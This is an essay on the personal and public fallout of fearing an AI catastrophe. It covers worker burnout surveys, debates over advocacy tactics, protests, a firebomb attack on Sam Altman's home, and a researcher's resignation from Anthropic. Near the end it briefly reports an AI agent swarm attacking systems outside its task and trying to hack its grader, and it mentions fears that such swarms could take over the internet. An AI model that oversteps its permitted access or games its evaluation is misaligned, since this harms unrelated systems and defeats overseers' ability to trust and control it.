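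Children are a harder case, because having a child is an all-or-nothing decision. One parent in the effective altruism movement wrote on its forum that they could hardly bear to think about their son not reaching adulthood. It helped to remember how happy he is, and that it is good he has been alive at all. A friend had also pointed out that AI might lengthen his life on average, since he could live enormously longer if things go well. This is less comforting than it sounds, because a small chance of a very long life can raise the average even if he will probably die young. Another parent, who lectures on global catastrophes, replied that his own two-year-old was still more likely than not to reach old age, and had faced worse odds in neonatal intensive care.

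These are reasons to be glad of a child one already has, and they don't necessarily justify having another. But if the world ended in ten years, money saved in a pension would have done its owner no good, while a child born now would have had ten years of life. People who think a short, happy life is worth having can expect catastrophe and still want children. Those who care most about sparing a child an early death may decide against having one even if they think catastrophe is much less likely.

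## Psychological strain among people who work on these risks

People who work on preventing a catastrophe have to think about it all day, besides facing the questions about pensions and children that may confront anyone who expects one. Rodriguez (2026) discussed the strain of such work with Spencer Greenberg, the founder of Clearer Thinking, on a podcast by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling global problems. Greenberg's team had surveyed people in these jobs, and Rodriguez had spoken to therapists who mostly treat them.

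### Greenberg's survey

Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The median respondent chose six psychological difficulties from a list. The most common was trouble switching off after work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (60%), a secret fear of not being good enough for one's job. Burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety (54%) were also common. Fewer people reported loneliness (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), relationship difficulties connected to their work (28%) or fear of death (22%).

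About half (52%) said the difficulties made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression. The usual problem was persistent strain in people who were still doing their jobs. One wrote that because the need is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough".

These percentages are probably too high for the workforce as a whole. Clearer Thinking recruited people with an open invitation to a survey about psychological challenges, and those who have such challenges are more likely to accept. If 30% of workers had burned out and were three times as likely as the others to take part, there would be 9 burned-out respondents for every 7 others. Burnout would then appear in 56% of responses, close to what Greenberg found. A couple of respondents also complained that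 they had no way to say the work had improved their mental health.

The invitation covered animal welfare, climate change and global health as well as AI safety, and Greenberg's team included people who build up the effective altruism movement. People sometimes cite the results as a survey of AI safety researchers, but the figures combine groups who may be distressed for quite different reasons, such as watching footage from slaughterhouses or expecting AI to kill everyone.

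### The danger or the job?

The obvious explanation for the strain is the subject, because the stakes seem limitless and friends and relatives often don't see why the work matters. The therapists told Rodriguez that some clients feel a constant, low-level sense of emergency, check the news compulsively and feel unable to slow down. They said others work intensely until they are exhausted, then start again.

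Bene, who comments on the effective altruism movement's forum but doesn't work in the field, thinks this explanation is partly true but also flattering, because it lets people attribute ordinary exhaustion to the importance of their work. Bene compares Greenberg's respondents to early-career academics, who also work long hours and compete for status.

| Difficulty | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
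|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their five main concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of PhD students often had such thoughts |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of doctoral researchers were severely lonely, during the pandemic |
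| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving over their mental health |

The comparison is rough because a chatbot found the academic figures for Bene in separate studies that asked different questions, and because it is easier to tick "depression" on a list than to reach a clinical threshold. The table suggests only that Greenberg's respondents don't clearly stand out.

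Another commenter replied that academics have bad pay and little job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If both groups suffer about equally, something else must be causing strain among AI safety workers, most likely the subject itself. Bene answered that many of them have no secure job either. By one estimate, AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, while people who run training programmes projected 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026. Many fellowships last between nine weeks and five months, after which fellows have to apply for something else. MATS, a leading programme, has recently accepted only 4% to 7% of applicants. In the one cohort it followed up, three of 18 people were unemployed five months later. As Bene acknowledges, the number of fellowships in a year can't be compared directly with the number of people employed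 at one time, but temporary work is clearly common.

*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* attributes most burnout to a lack of hope, because people are working on something they don't expect to succeed. *EA is bad for mental health* attributes much of the harm to effective altruism itself and says parts of its philosophy conflict with basic principles of mental health. The movement's 2022 survey seems to contradict this. Most respondents said their involvement had been neutral or good for them, according to *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, by members of the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team. But people harmed by the movement may already have left, and the team knows of no study that compares members with similar people outside it.

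In September 2026, *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"; 이, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that several staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the newest models, had taken leave or sought counselling for psychological problems. Four people familiar with the matter blamed both the intense testing before each release and the unexpectedly fast progress of AI. Faster progress gives the staff more to fear and more to test, so they may not be able to tell whether fear or workload is causing the strain.

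A researcher could test whether the strain comes from insecure work or from the subject itself by comparing four groups of machine-learning researchers. Two groups would have short fellowships and two permanent posts. Within each pair, one group would work on catastrophic risk and the other on something ordinary, such as medical imaging. If insecure work causes the strain, both groups of fellows should report more of it than the permanent staff. If the subject causes it, both groups working on catastrophic risk should report more than the other two. Both causes could contribute, and their effects might add up.

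A study would have to ask everyone the same questions before they start the job and again a year later, because people who are already anxious may be drawn to working on catastrophes. In *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, makataomu (2026) describes trying to enter AI safety from a region with few contacts in the field, after many years of being prone to depressive feelings, and repeatedly mistaking symptoms for a lack of discipline. If such a person were surveyed only after starting work, the researcher could blame the job, the subject or the isolation for something that began much earlier. The researcher should also ask whether each person's friends and colleagues share the worry, to test whether being misunderstood makes the worry harder to bear.

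### Climate scientists

Climate scientists are only a partial comparison, because nearly all experts in their field accept the danger they study. In 2021 the journal Nature surveyed 233 scientists who had helped write a United Nations climate assessment, and 92 replied. More than 60% of those who replied said they felt anxiety, grief or other distress because of climate change, and almost half had reconsidered major decisions such as where to live or whether to have children. Most scientists who write these assessments are established researchers, so short contracts probably explain little of their distress.

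That gives some support to the view that the subject itself causes the strain. But Nature asked specifically about distress over climate change, which many in the public also feel, so its survey can't show whether climate scientists are unhappier than, say, geologists with similar jobs.

In a 2017 study, the geographers Lesley Head and Theresa Harada interviewed a small group of climate scientists in Australia, where public attacks on climate science were common. The scientists coped partly by distancing themselves from their feelings and presenting themselves as dispassionate experts. This may be harder for people whose job is to persuade others to be alarmed. People who work on AI risk also sometimes wonder whether their whole field is a mistake, which climate scientists rarely have to do.

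### Why therapy can fail

Ramaiz (2026), a clinician, says in *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers* that AI workers often spend their first few therapy sessions explaining their job and why it is unusual, which leaves them feeling disconnected. Ramaiz plans to hold free online classes for therapists in January 2027 and publish a directory of those who complete them. Therapists without this training may also learn about fears of AI from their other clients. In October, Coleman (2026) reported in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* that more people were bringing such fears to therapy.

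Therapists who know little about AI risk may treat fear of an AI catastrophe as irrational. Cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment for anxiety, includes an exercise in which clients weigh the evidence for and against a worrying thought. For example, someone who thinks a friend dislikes them because the friend hasn't replied to a message may feel better after considering other explanations. Greenberg thinks the exercise doesn't help people who fear an AI catastrophe, because they have usually thought about the evidence at length already and found it frightening. A therapist who suggests the exercise can seem not to have listened to them.

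Greenberg's objection is strongest for the belief that AI is dangerous. The exercise might still help with narrower beliefs, such as the belief that taking a weekend off could decide whether humanity survives. Greenberg comes close to using it himself when he tells Rodriguez that anyone certain of doom is overconfident.

Greenberg is also wary of a mistaken form of exposure, the principle that people become less afraid by facing what they fear. Someone who reads every alarming headline about AI may believe they are doing this. Greenberg compares them to a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. The friend checks the forecast constantly and boards only if the weather is perfect, so he learns only that flying is safe for people who check. Rodriguez anticipated the objection that flying really is safe and AI may not be, and answered that reading every headline doesn't make anybody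 safer.

Greenberg asks how much fear is useful instead of disputing the danger. He borrows a question from the psychiatrist David Burns, who asks patients to imagine a dial that sets the strength of an emotion. Rodriguez said she would turn her fear down a long way but not to zero. A therapist can ask this without having an opinion on AI. Greenberg also recommends acceptance, in which a person stops mentally rebelling against the possibility of disaster but keeps working to prevent it, as a seriously ill patient might.

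Ordinary support often helps. Among the remedies they had tried, respondents were most likely to name therapy, medication and talking to friends and family as helpful. Greenberg suggests telling friends how the work feels instead of arguing about the facts, although some warners, like Häggström, want to discuss the facts. Therapy designed for this community may work better still, but the evidence is thin. Rethink Wellbeing, which runs such a programme, says participants' self-reported symptoms of anxiety and depression fell by roughly 20% to 30%. People tend to sign up when they feel unusually bad, so some would have improved anyway.

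Therapists who specialise in this group could make the opposite mistake. If they share a client's fear, they may not notice when it is much greater than the client's own estimate of the danger would justify.

### Meaning, company and special knowledge

Some people feel better for doing this work. Several of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem, because doing something was easier to bear than dread. He relates this to behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which people resume activities they used to value, even if they expect no pleasure from them. The work can also give people a purpose, and it brings them together with others who share that purpose.

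Socializing mainly with others in the field can also add to the strain. Greenberg thinks people sometimes compete to be the hardest worker because they expect others to admire them for it. On visits to the San Francisco Bay Area, he has been shocked to find that nobody at social events could talk about anything except AI. Many respondents advised newcomers to keep friends outside the field. Friendships within the field can break down over whether it is right to work for an AI company, since each friend may suspect the other of contributing to the catastrophe.

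Rodriguez remembers a high when she first came to believe in existential risks. She felt she had learned something important and true that few people took seriously, and the ideas were as interesting as good science fiction. The therapists told her this reaction is common. Greenberg finds it unsurprising, because special knowledge about the fate of the world is attractive in any field.

The feeling of seeing what others miss is just as attractive when the belief is false. Some of Dorothy Martin's followers presumably enjoyed being among the few who expected the flood she predicted. People who like this feeling have a reason, unrelated to the evidence, to keep believing. They may also take every doubter as further proof that their insight is rare.

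Believing that they may be among the few who can make a difference can make the work more exhausting for people. Rodriguez admits that some of her guilt about resting comes from this belief. She now thinks it more realistic that a few extra hours of her work each week won't decide whether things go well.

### Self-doubt when experts disagree

Rodriguez also describes believing that her work has incredibly high stakes while wondering whether "we're wrong about the whole AI thing". Praise for her talent doesn't ease this doubt because, unlike imposter syndrome, it concerns the importance of the work rather than her ability. Settling the question wouldn't bring comfort either, since years of work may have been wasted if the sceptics are right, and everyone is in danger if they are wrong.

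Greenberg advises people to have an opinion but hold it a little tentatively, because many clever people who have studied the subject just as much disagree. Philosophers have argued for decades about how tentative to be, usually when the disagreement is between peers, meaning people who are equally well informed and equally likely to be right.

Conciliationists, including David Christensen and Adam Elga, think that people should become much less confident when they learn that a peer disagrees with them. In Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One works out that each owes $43, and the other gets $45. Neither has any independent reason to think the other made the mistake, so each should take both answers equally seriously.

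Suppose a warner puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% and a respected colleague puts it at 1%. A simple average is 25.5%. Some forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 1 and 1 to 99. That gives odds of about 1 to 10, or a probability of 9%. Either method lowers the warner's estimate a lot and raises the colleague's. Both results are high enough to justify working on the problem, though at 9% it would be hard to justify a large personal sacrifice such as giving up a pension.

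Defenders of the steadfast view reply that a person who has judged the evidence correctly needn't give way just because someone else has misjudged it. The philosopher Thomas Kelly (not the Kelly who studied Dorothy Martin's group) argued for a version of this in 2005. But each side believes it judged correctly. Peter van Inwagen was puzzled that David Lewis, a philosopher he greatly admired, disagreed with him about free will. Van Inwagen's best guess was that he had some insight he could not communicate to Lewis. A warner who said the same would be making another claim to special knowledge. Kelly later took a middle position, that both the original evidence and the opinions of peers count.

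Jennifer Lackey thinks that whether to keep a belief when someone disagrees depends on how well supported it was before the disagreement. If one of two diners splitting a bill says that each person owes $450, more than the entire bill, the other can safely keep their own figure. No estimate of p(doom) has anything like that support, so her view offers little help to someone who is sure of either 99% or zero.

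Disputes about AI are more complicated than a disagreement over a restaurant bill. Elga points out that when two people disagree about many related questions, each may reasonably doubt that the other is a peer. Hinton and LeCun, for instance, disagree about both whether AI systems would seek control and how dangerous that would be. But either side could use this reasoning to dismiss everyone on the other. It is fairer to judge each person by their record on questions that have since been settled, such as earlier forecasts of what AI would be able to do.

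Conciliation is compatible with arguing for a minority view. If all researchers reported only the average opinion, nobody would learn their individual judgements. A warner can give an estimate based on their own reading of the arguments, but use one adjusted for disagreement when deciding how to live.

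## Cautious wording, blunt warnings and street protest

Advocates who have settled on an estimate of the danger still have to decide how to talk about it. Some think they should look and sound as ordinary as possible and ask for modest things. Others think hedging is what makes the warning seem odd, and a few have blocked office doors or gone on hunger strike to get attention.

### Earning permission to be odd

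The cautious side can draw on a theory from the psychologist Edwin Hollander's *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (1958). He defined idiosyncrasy credit as how far a person may depart from a group's expectations before the others punish it. Members earn credit by being good at what the group does, and by qualities such as friendliness or status outside the group. Each departure uses up some credit, and a member who has none left no longer belongs. Hollander used this to explain how leaders can both follow a group's norms and change them. They conform first, and the credit they earn lets them deviate later.

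In Hollander's account, the same oddity hurts a respected member's standing less than a marginal member's, and a person builds up credit separately in each group. Sagan had enormous credit with television viewers, but much less with the scientists who voted on his Academy membership. Hinton had built up decades of credit with AI researchers before he warned them about their work.

The 1958 article contains no experiment. Hollander ran one in 1960 and found that a competent group member had more influence if he kept to the rules at first and broke them later. But when Ralph Wahrman and Meredith Pugh tried something similar in 1972, a competent man who broke the rules from the start had more influence, though the others liked him less.

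Peter Wildeford, a member of the effective altruism movement, proposed much the same idea in *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely* (2014). He argued that someone who urges friends to give half their income to MIRI, become vegan, arrange to have their bodies frozen and support open borders will meet a lot of resistance, but might succeed with one of these. He recommended dressing conventionally and favouring ordinary-sounding policies that are almost as good as the stranger ones. He also suggested that organisations such as 80,000 Hours say little about AI risk and leave it to MIRI. 80,000 Hours has since made AI its main subject.

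Wildeford thought his evidence was fairly weak, and commenters found several problems with the idea of a fixed budget. An unusual opinion can make some people listen more closely, including the rich or eminent early supporters a new cause most needs. People who adjust their beliefs to fit in may lose track of which ones are true. One commenter had always been seen as odd and had come to feel that every odd thing they did made the world worse. They pointed out that the idea is especially hard on people whose appearance or neurological condition already makes them stand out.

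In 2022 Wildeford wrote that readers had taken the post more seriously than he wanted, and that he wasn't sure it had done more good than harm. He now thought the movement had enough credibility to be weird. This fits Hollander's theory, since a group that had earned credit could start to use it. But FTX collapsed that November, and the movement lost much of its credit because of a donor's conduct rather than the oddness of its ideas.

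### Jobs and children before extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, recommend a different kind of caution. They take the risk of extinction seriously and work for organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation, but they think campaigners should talk about jobs and children. People, they suggest, avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay little attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

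In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk came fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract goes too far in calling it the weakest theme "across all demographics".

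The method ranks messages against each other, so a message could come last even if it moved a lot of people. Three wordings also can't represent every way of talking about extinction, and a single wording can matter a lot. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for the mental-health theme. The test also measured what people found compelling, not what they did afterwards. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that their psychological explanations apply to AI.

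Their plan also depends on public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide leading to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which could also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. Listeners may also feel misled, and lose trust, if they learn that a campaigner who talks about jobs is mainly afraid of extinction.

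### The case for saying it plainly

Soares thinks that most people who fear extinction are too timid. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), which he wrote three months before his book with Yudkowsky came out, he argues that listeners treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to treat the threat as obvious and serious if the speaker does. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest warning was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might start to wipe out humanity in as little as three years.

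Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and ask for tougher rules. They didn't, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. A friend who had helped write the bill concluded that it was slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been milder. Soares concluded that it was too mild to make sense, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. He thinks politicians therefore took it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry. He admits that the episode doesn't show which of them was right.

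A year after the veto, California passed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. That supports the friend's view, at least about which laws can pass. But its passage doesn't show that the law is strong enough to prevent a catastrophe, which is what Soares cares about.

Soares found better support in the early praise for the book, which is extremely blunt. He and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most of the elected officials and people working in AI whom they asked declined to comment, and members of Congress who praised it privately wouldn't do so in public. People may also endorse a book because they want its subject discussed, without accepting its conclusion. The praise shows that blunt authors can get eminent people to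 listen, but the officials' silence suggests that agreeing with them in public was still risky.

Readers debated *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* on LessWrong. One agreed that people should state their concerns without shame, but thought it a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't find it obvious, because the listener may feel stupid or decide that the speaker is an ideologue. Soares answered that he was asking people to name the real problem, which they can do politely and without pretending to be certain. His examples of cowardice include telling people to worry "even if you think the chance of it happening is very small" when the speaker thinks the chance is large. Another reader had noticed that this line makes many people suspect a trick, which is the same objection people make to Pascal's mugging.

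Bluntness also gives critics something definite to argue with. In November 2025 Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument for them to answer. They responded to Yudkowsky and Soares's book because it came closest to one.

### What each side predicts

| Choice | Cautious advocates expect | Blunt advocates expect | Evidence so far |
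|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing up extinction early | Listeners take the speaker less seriously on everything | Listeners take the danger about as seriously as the speaker does | Mostly anecdotes |
| Campaigning on jobs or children | More people act, and the resulting laws also reduce larger risks | Officials treat AI as an ordinary industry | Americans preferred these messages; the effect on larger risks is unproved |
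| Asking for a mild law | It passes, and lawmakers can strengthen it later | It looks pointless or suspicious | SB 1047 failed and the milder SB 53 passed |

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Trippenbach and colleagues changed the subject of the message, whereas Soares is mostly concerned with whether people say what they believe. A better test would vary both. Researchers could film one speaker warning about jobs and about extinction, each once apologetically and once plainly, and show each viewer one of the four films at random. A month later they could ask what the viewers believed, whether they trusted the speaker, and whether they had contacted a politician. If both extinction films lowered trust and action, the result would support caution, but if viewers dismissed only the apologetic one, it would support Soares.

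The result might also depend on whether the forecast proves right. In a 2007 experiment by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, mock jurors found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one, but reversed that judgment after learning that both had made a mistake. A blunt warner could therefore gain attention now but lose more credibility than a cautious one if a specific forecast fails, as Sagan's did in Kuwait.

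Soares loosely predicted "a real chance" that politicians, journalists and neighbours would take extinction from AI seriously by the end of 2025. The book became a bestseller in September 2025, but existential risk came last in the message test a month later. Public worry was widespread by September 2026, but by then AI had improved a great deal and company insiders had issued their own warnings, so neither side can claim credit for the change.

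### Marches, blockades and hunger strikes

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international halt to training the most powerful AI systems until developers can show that the systems are safe. Its members write to politicians and hold legal demonstrations. PauseAI says its early protests outside Microsoft and OpenAI were partly meant to make the companies acknowledge the risks. In June 2025, dozens of its supporters protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking a promise about safety reports. The protest helped publicise the issue, and two months later 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter making the same complaint.

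Stop AI, a smaller group in San Francisco, demands a permanent ban on superintelligence and uses civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them. In November 2025, an investigator for the members' lawyers walked onto a stage in San Francisco to hand Altman a subpoena for the members' trial, and some of the audience booed.

Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's organisers, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office at the start of September 2025. He wanted the company to stop developing more powerful AI and help end the race to build it. A few days later Michaël Trazzi began another outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet soon joined him. They made a narrower demand, that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, say publicly that the company would stop releasing new frontier models if the other leading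 developers agreed to stop too. Trazzi ended his strike on medical advice after about a week. Sheremet stopped after 16 days and Reichstadter after about a month.

Neither company made the promise. Google DeepMind replied that safety was a top priority and that there would be different views on AI. The strikers said a few employees had talked to them and shared some of their fears. Technology reporters covered the strikes but wrote mostly about the strikers. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in, and he said he thought so. Trazzi had asked for something close to this, but there is no evidence that the strike prompted Hassabis's answer.

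A hunger strike is strong evidence that the striker is sincere, but it gives onlookers no new reason to think that AI is dangerous. Some will look into the striker's argument to understand why a sane person would do this, while others will decide that the striker is mentally unwell.

### Experiments on protest tactics

No one seems to have polled the passers-by, but psychologists have measured how people react to accounts of other protests. In 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments on causes that included animal rights, abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Participants learned about either a moderate protest or an extreme one, defined as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a highway or damaging property. In all six experiments, people supported the movement less if its protest was extreme, and in five they also supported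 its cause less. Whatever their own politics, participants identified less with extreme protesters. Extreme protests can also attract attention and put pressure on institutions, so Feinberg's team called this tradeoff an activist's dilemma.

By that definition, Stop AI's blockades are at least mildly extreme, while a hunger strike harms only the striker and disrupts little. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about Reichstadter's month-long hunger strike outside Anthropic.

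A radical group can still increase support for moderate groups in the same movement. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg reported two experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. All participants read about the same moderate group, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. When the radical group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, the moderate group seemed less radical by contrast and gained support. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

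The two sets of results are compatible because the first concerns support for the group that behaves badly and the second, support for another group alongside it. A real campaign in Britain produced a similar but small effect. After Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022, support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose by less than three percentage points among people surveyed both before and after.

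For Stop AI to help PauseAI in this way, the public has to know that they are separate organisations. The experimenters made sure their readers knew this, but in real life the groups have similar names and campaign on the same subject, and news reports often mention them together.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It started a small fire on a metal gate and hurt nobody. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. According to *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), he told guards he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside". Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas.

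Prosecutors allege that he travelled to California to kill Altman (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty to a state charge of attempted murder. He also faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm (HSToday, *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home*, 2026). Maxwell reported in June that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout (*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

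Fear of AI seems to have been part of the motive. Police say he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction" in which the writer threatened Altman and wrote of having to lead by example. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* reports that his online posts became more urgent, until he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The Oregon television station KTVZ reports that he had also talked with the hosts of the podcast The Last Invention about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs," an allusion to the man accused of killing a health insurance executive in 2024.

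His lawyer gave another explanation at a hearing in July, saying that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The two explanations can both be true, because people with psychosis often build their delusions from fears they have met elsewhere.

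Advocacy groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that both protest groups denied the suspect had ever been a member, under a headline about groups "facing questions". But he had used their online forums. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous. According to KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

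Stop AI had faced a similar problem five months earlier. In November 2025 it reported that one of its founders had disappeared and might be a danger to himself or others. It knew of no specific threat, but it alerted the AI companies' security teams. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. PauseAI's American branch separately condemned violence.

After the attack on Altman's home, some commentators called the suspect a "PauseAI activist", and others blamed people who warn about AI in general. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some X users replied that AI executives had often predicted disaster themselves. Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but asked people to calm their rhetoric.

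The serious version of the charge is that telling people a company is about to kill everybody gives them a reason to stop it by force. Critics also point to Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time, which said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air, though that article was about states enforcing a treaty. Killing one executive would not end a race among several companies in several countries, so someone who believes the warning has good practical as well as moral reasons to reject such attacks. But an unstable reader may not follow the reasoning that far.

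Belief in the danger is also a very poor predictor of violence. Quinnipiac's September poll implies that roughly 100 million American adults are very concerned about the threat to human survival, and hardly any have attacked anyone. A tiny risk per person can still matter when so many people are afraid. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told the Inquirer that it would be wrong to blame the AI safety community, but it was time to think about how to stop people becoming extremists. That is a reasonable request, and advocates can act on it while still saying what they believe.

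### The label "doomer"

Fortune published Lozano and Oyekanmi's Associated Press report under a headline that called the suspect "a 20-year-old AI doomer". The word "doomer" doesn't appear in the report. Newspapers and bloggers also use it for university professors who want safety tests.

"Doomer" is convenient because the neutral descriptions are long, and some people jokingly apply it to themselves. But it covers both Hinton and Yampolskiy, whose estimates of the risk are far apart. It also suggests someone who has given up, whereas PauseAI's members demonstrate because they think people can still prevent the catastrophe. And it suggests that a person expects doom by temperament, rather than because of evidence a listener could ask about. Activist stereotypes already lead listeners to suppose this.

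The label "doomer" may also affect the people who accept it. The investor Paul Graham has argued that people think badly about anything that has become part of their identity, and should therefore keep their identities small. A researcher who learns something new and lowers their estimate of the risk from 30% to 5% may feel that they are deserting their friends if they are all known as doomers.

These effects are plausible but untested. Researchers could show readers the same warning, attributed to either an "AI doomer" or an "AI safety researcher", and compare how many in each group believe it.

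PauseAI advises its supporters not to get angry when people call them cultists or accuse them of helping companies advertise their products, because such accusations can come from fear and denial. This advice may help supporters stay polite, but the explanation is too convenient, because it would let them discount any critic, including one who had found a real mistake in their argument.

The label "doomer" probably does moderate groups the most harm after an act of violence. Simpson's experiments suggest that people may think better of a peaceful group when they compare it with a violent one, but readers who know both groups only as doomers have no reason to compare them.

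## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence.

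He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. The blogger paddo quotes the later posts in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Coxon described Anthropic's staff there as "locked in a race" because they trust nobody else to act responsibly, and suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

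Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. "Whistleblower" is therefore too strong a word, since he was judging the race among AI companies rather than reporting misconduct.

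### Colleagues, Amodei and the politicians

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after Coxon's post about what AI builders believe. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The news site Zeteo collected similar replies in *Here Are 9 AI Experts Warning It Could Kill Us All* (2026). Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the fear common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wouldn't give a probability of extinction but found the pace of development "frankly terrifying". The replies show that some insiders share the fear, but they don't show how many do, because colleagues who disagreed had less reason to join in.

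Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, then tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

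Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) highlighted his belief that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

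The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but they agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

Amodei's position had also shifted somewhat since January, when he urged readers of *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) to "avoid doomerism". He complained that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought this caricatured people more worried than Amodei, and took Amodei's message to be that AI might kill everyone but nobody should say so too plainly. In September Amodei still maintained that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that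 time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. That is a reasonable scientific argument, but it also meant he did not have to admit that people he had found off-putting might have been right.

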